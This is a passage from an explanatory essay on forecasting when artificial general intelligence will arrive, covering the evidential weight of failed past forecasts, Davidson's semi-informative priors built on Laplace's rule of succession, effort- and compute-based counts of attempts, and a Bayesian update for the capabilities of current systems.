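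Failed forecasts are better evidence about the method used to make them. If ten forecasts made by the same method all fail, that is a reason to distrust the method. Simon and Newell inferred general intelligence from programs that handled logic, and anyone who makes the same inference today should expect to be wrong too. Forecasts based on language models differ from theirs because these programs already do a wide range of work. But like Moravec's forecasts, they assume that nothing else will turn out to be missing, and the earlier failures do count against that assumption.

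Counting each failed forecast separately also overstates the evidence they provide. The optimists of the 1960s knew each other, read the same papers and relied on the same kind of program, so five wrong dates from them are closer to one shared mistake than to five separate ones.

A poor record also doesn't show whether a forecast should be moved earlier or later. The researchers surveyed in 2022 could have cited sixty years of disappointment to defend their caution, but they were too cautious. Armstrong and Sotala concluded from their data that any date for AI deserves much more uncertainty, not that it should be later. Alexander warns against using "these forecasts are unreliable" as an excuse to move the date only in the direction one already prefers.

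### Odds from seventy years without success

Another argument from history is based on the number of years without AGI rather than on past forecasts. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, should believe about when AGI will arrive. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and whether it produced AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

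He starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

1 ÷ (n + 2).

The rule has an absurd consequence at the start. With n = 0, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a larger number that represents how hard the task seemed in advance. By comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that serious scientists have tried to build, he settled on first-year odds of about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. After n failures, the chance for the next year becomes

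1 ÷ (300 + n).

From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 failures, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The chance of ten more failures is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379,

because every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI within ten years is what remains, 10/379, or about 2.6%.

The table repeats the calculation for other first-year odds and compares it with what the same method would have given in 1956.

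| First-year odds | Chance within ten years, in 1956 | Chance within ten years, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

With odds of 1 in 300, seventy years of failure reduce the chance only from 3.2% to 2.6%. The final figure is low almost entirely because AGI was assumed to be very hard to begin with. Someone who always expected the task to take centuries learns little from seventy years without success. The failures are strong evidence only against the view that success would come almost at once, as Simon and Newell expected.

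### Counting effort instead of years

A year of research in the 1960s, with a few hundred researchers and slow computers, was a much smaller attempt at AGI than a year in the 2020s, so Davidson also counted attempts by effort. He treated each fixed percentage increase in researchers' total years of work, or in the computing used to develop the largest AI systems, as one attempt. In 2021, his central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers' work and 15% counting computing.

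A rough calculation shows why the answer rises. An IBM 704 of the mid-1950s, at 12,000 operations a second, did about 7 × 10^9 operations in a week. The largest training run of early 2025 used more than 10^26, an increase of about 54 doublings in seventy years. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the next ten years will bring another 20 doublings, more than a third as many as in the history of AI so far, in a seventh of the time.

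To compare the two fairly, the first-attempt odds should make success over the first seventy years equally likely on either count. Odds of 1 in 300 a year correspond to about 1 in 231 a doubling. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then

20 ÷ (230 + 54 + 20) ≈ 6.6%,

instead of 2.6%. If growth slows to one doubling a year, the decade contains only ten attempts and the chance falls to 3.4%. So this method, too, depends on how long companies can keep buying more chips.

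The starting year also matters. Someone who thinks computers before 2000 were too weak for a serious attempt can ignore the earlier failures. When Davidson started in 2000 and assumed high odds of success on the first attempt, he got a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 if attempts were measured in calendar years, and 28% if they were measured in computing. He then combined the versions, gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, and reached an overall estimate of 8% by 2036. He considered anything from 1% to 18% reasonable, and admitted that he had set the weights by intuition.

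The method deliberately leaves out all evidence of how close AGI is, including what current systems can do, how fast they are improving and what they still lack. It would give the same answer in 2026 if the best program were still the Logic Theorist and research spending had been the same. Davidson calls the result a prior, a starting probability that other evidence should change.

Bayes' rule shows how much the existence of today's AI systems should change the calendar estimate, which gives odds of 10 to 369 that AGI is less than ten years away. If someone thinks systems as capable as those of 2026 are ten times more likely to exist in a world where AGI is that close than in one where it isn't, the odds become 100 to 369, a probability of 21%. If the factor is 30, the probability is 45%. Collections of old forecasts can't supply this factor, because it depends on whether today's systems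 are close to AGI or, like the Logic Theorist, are impressive only at tasks that suit their method.
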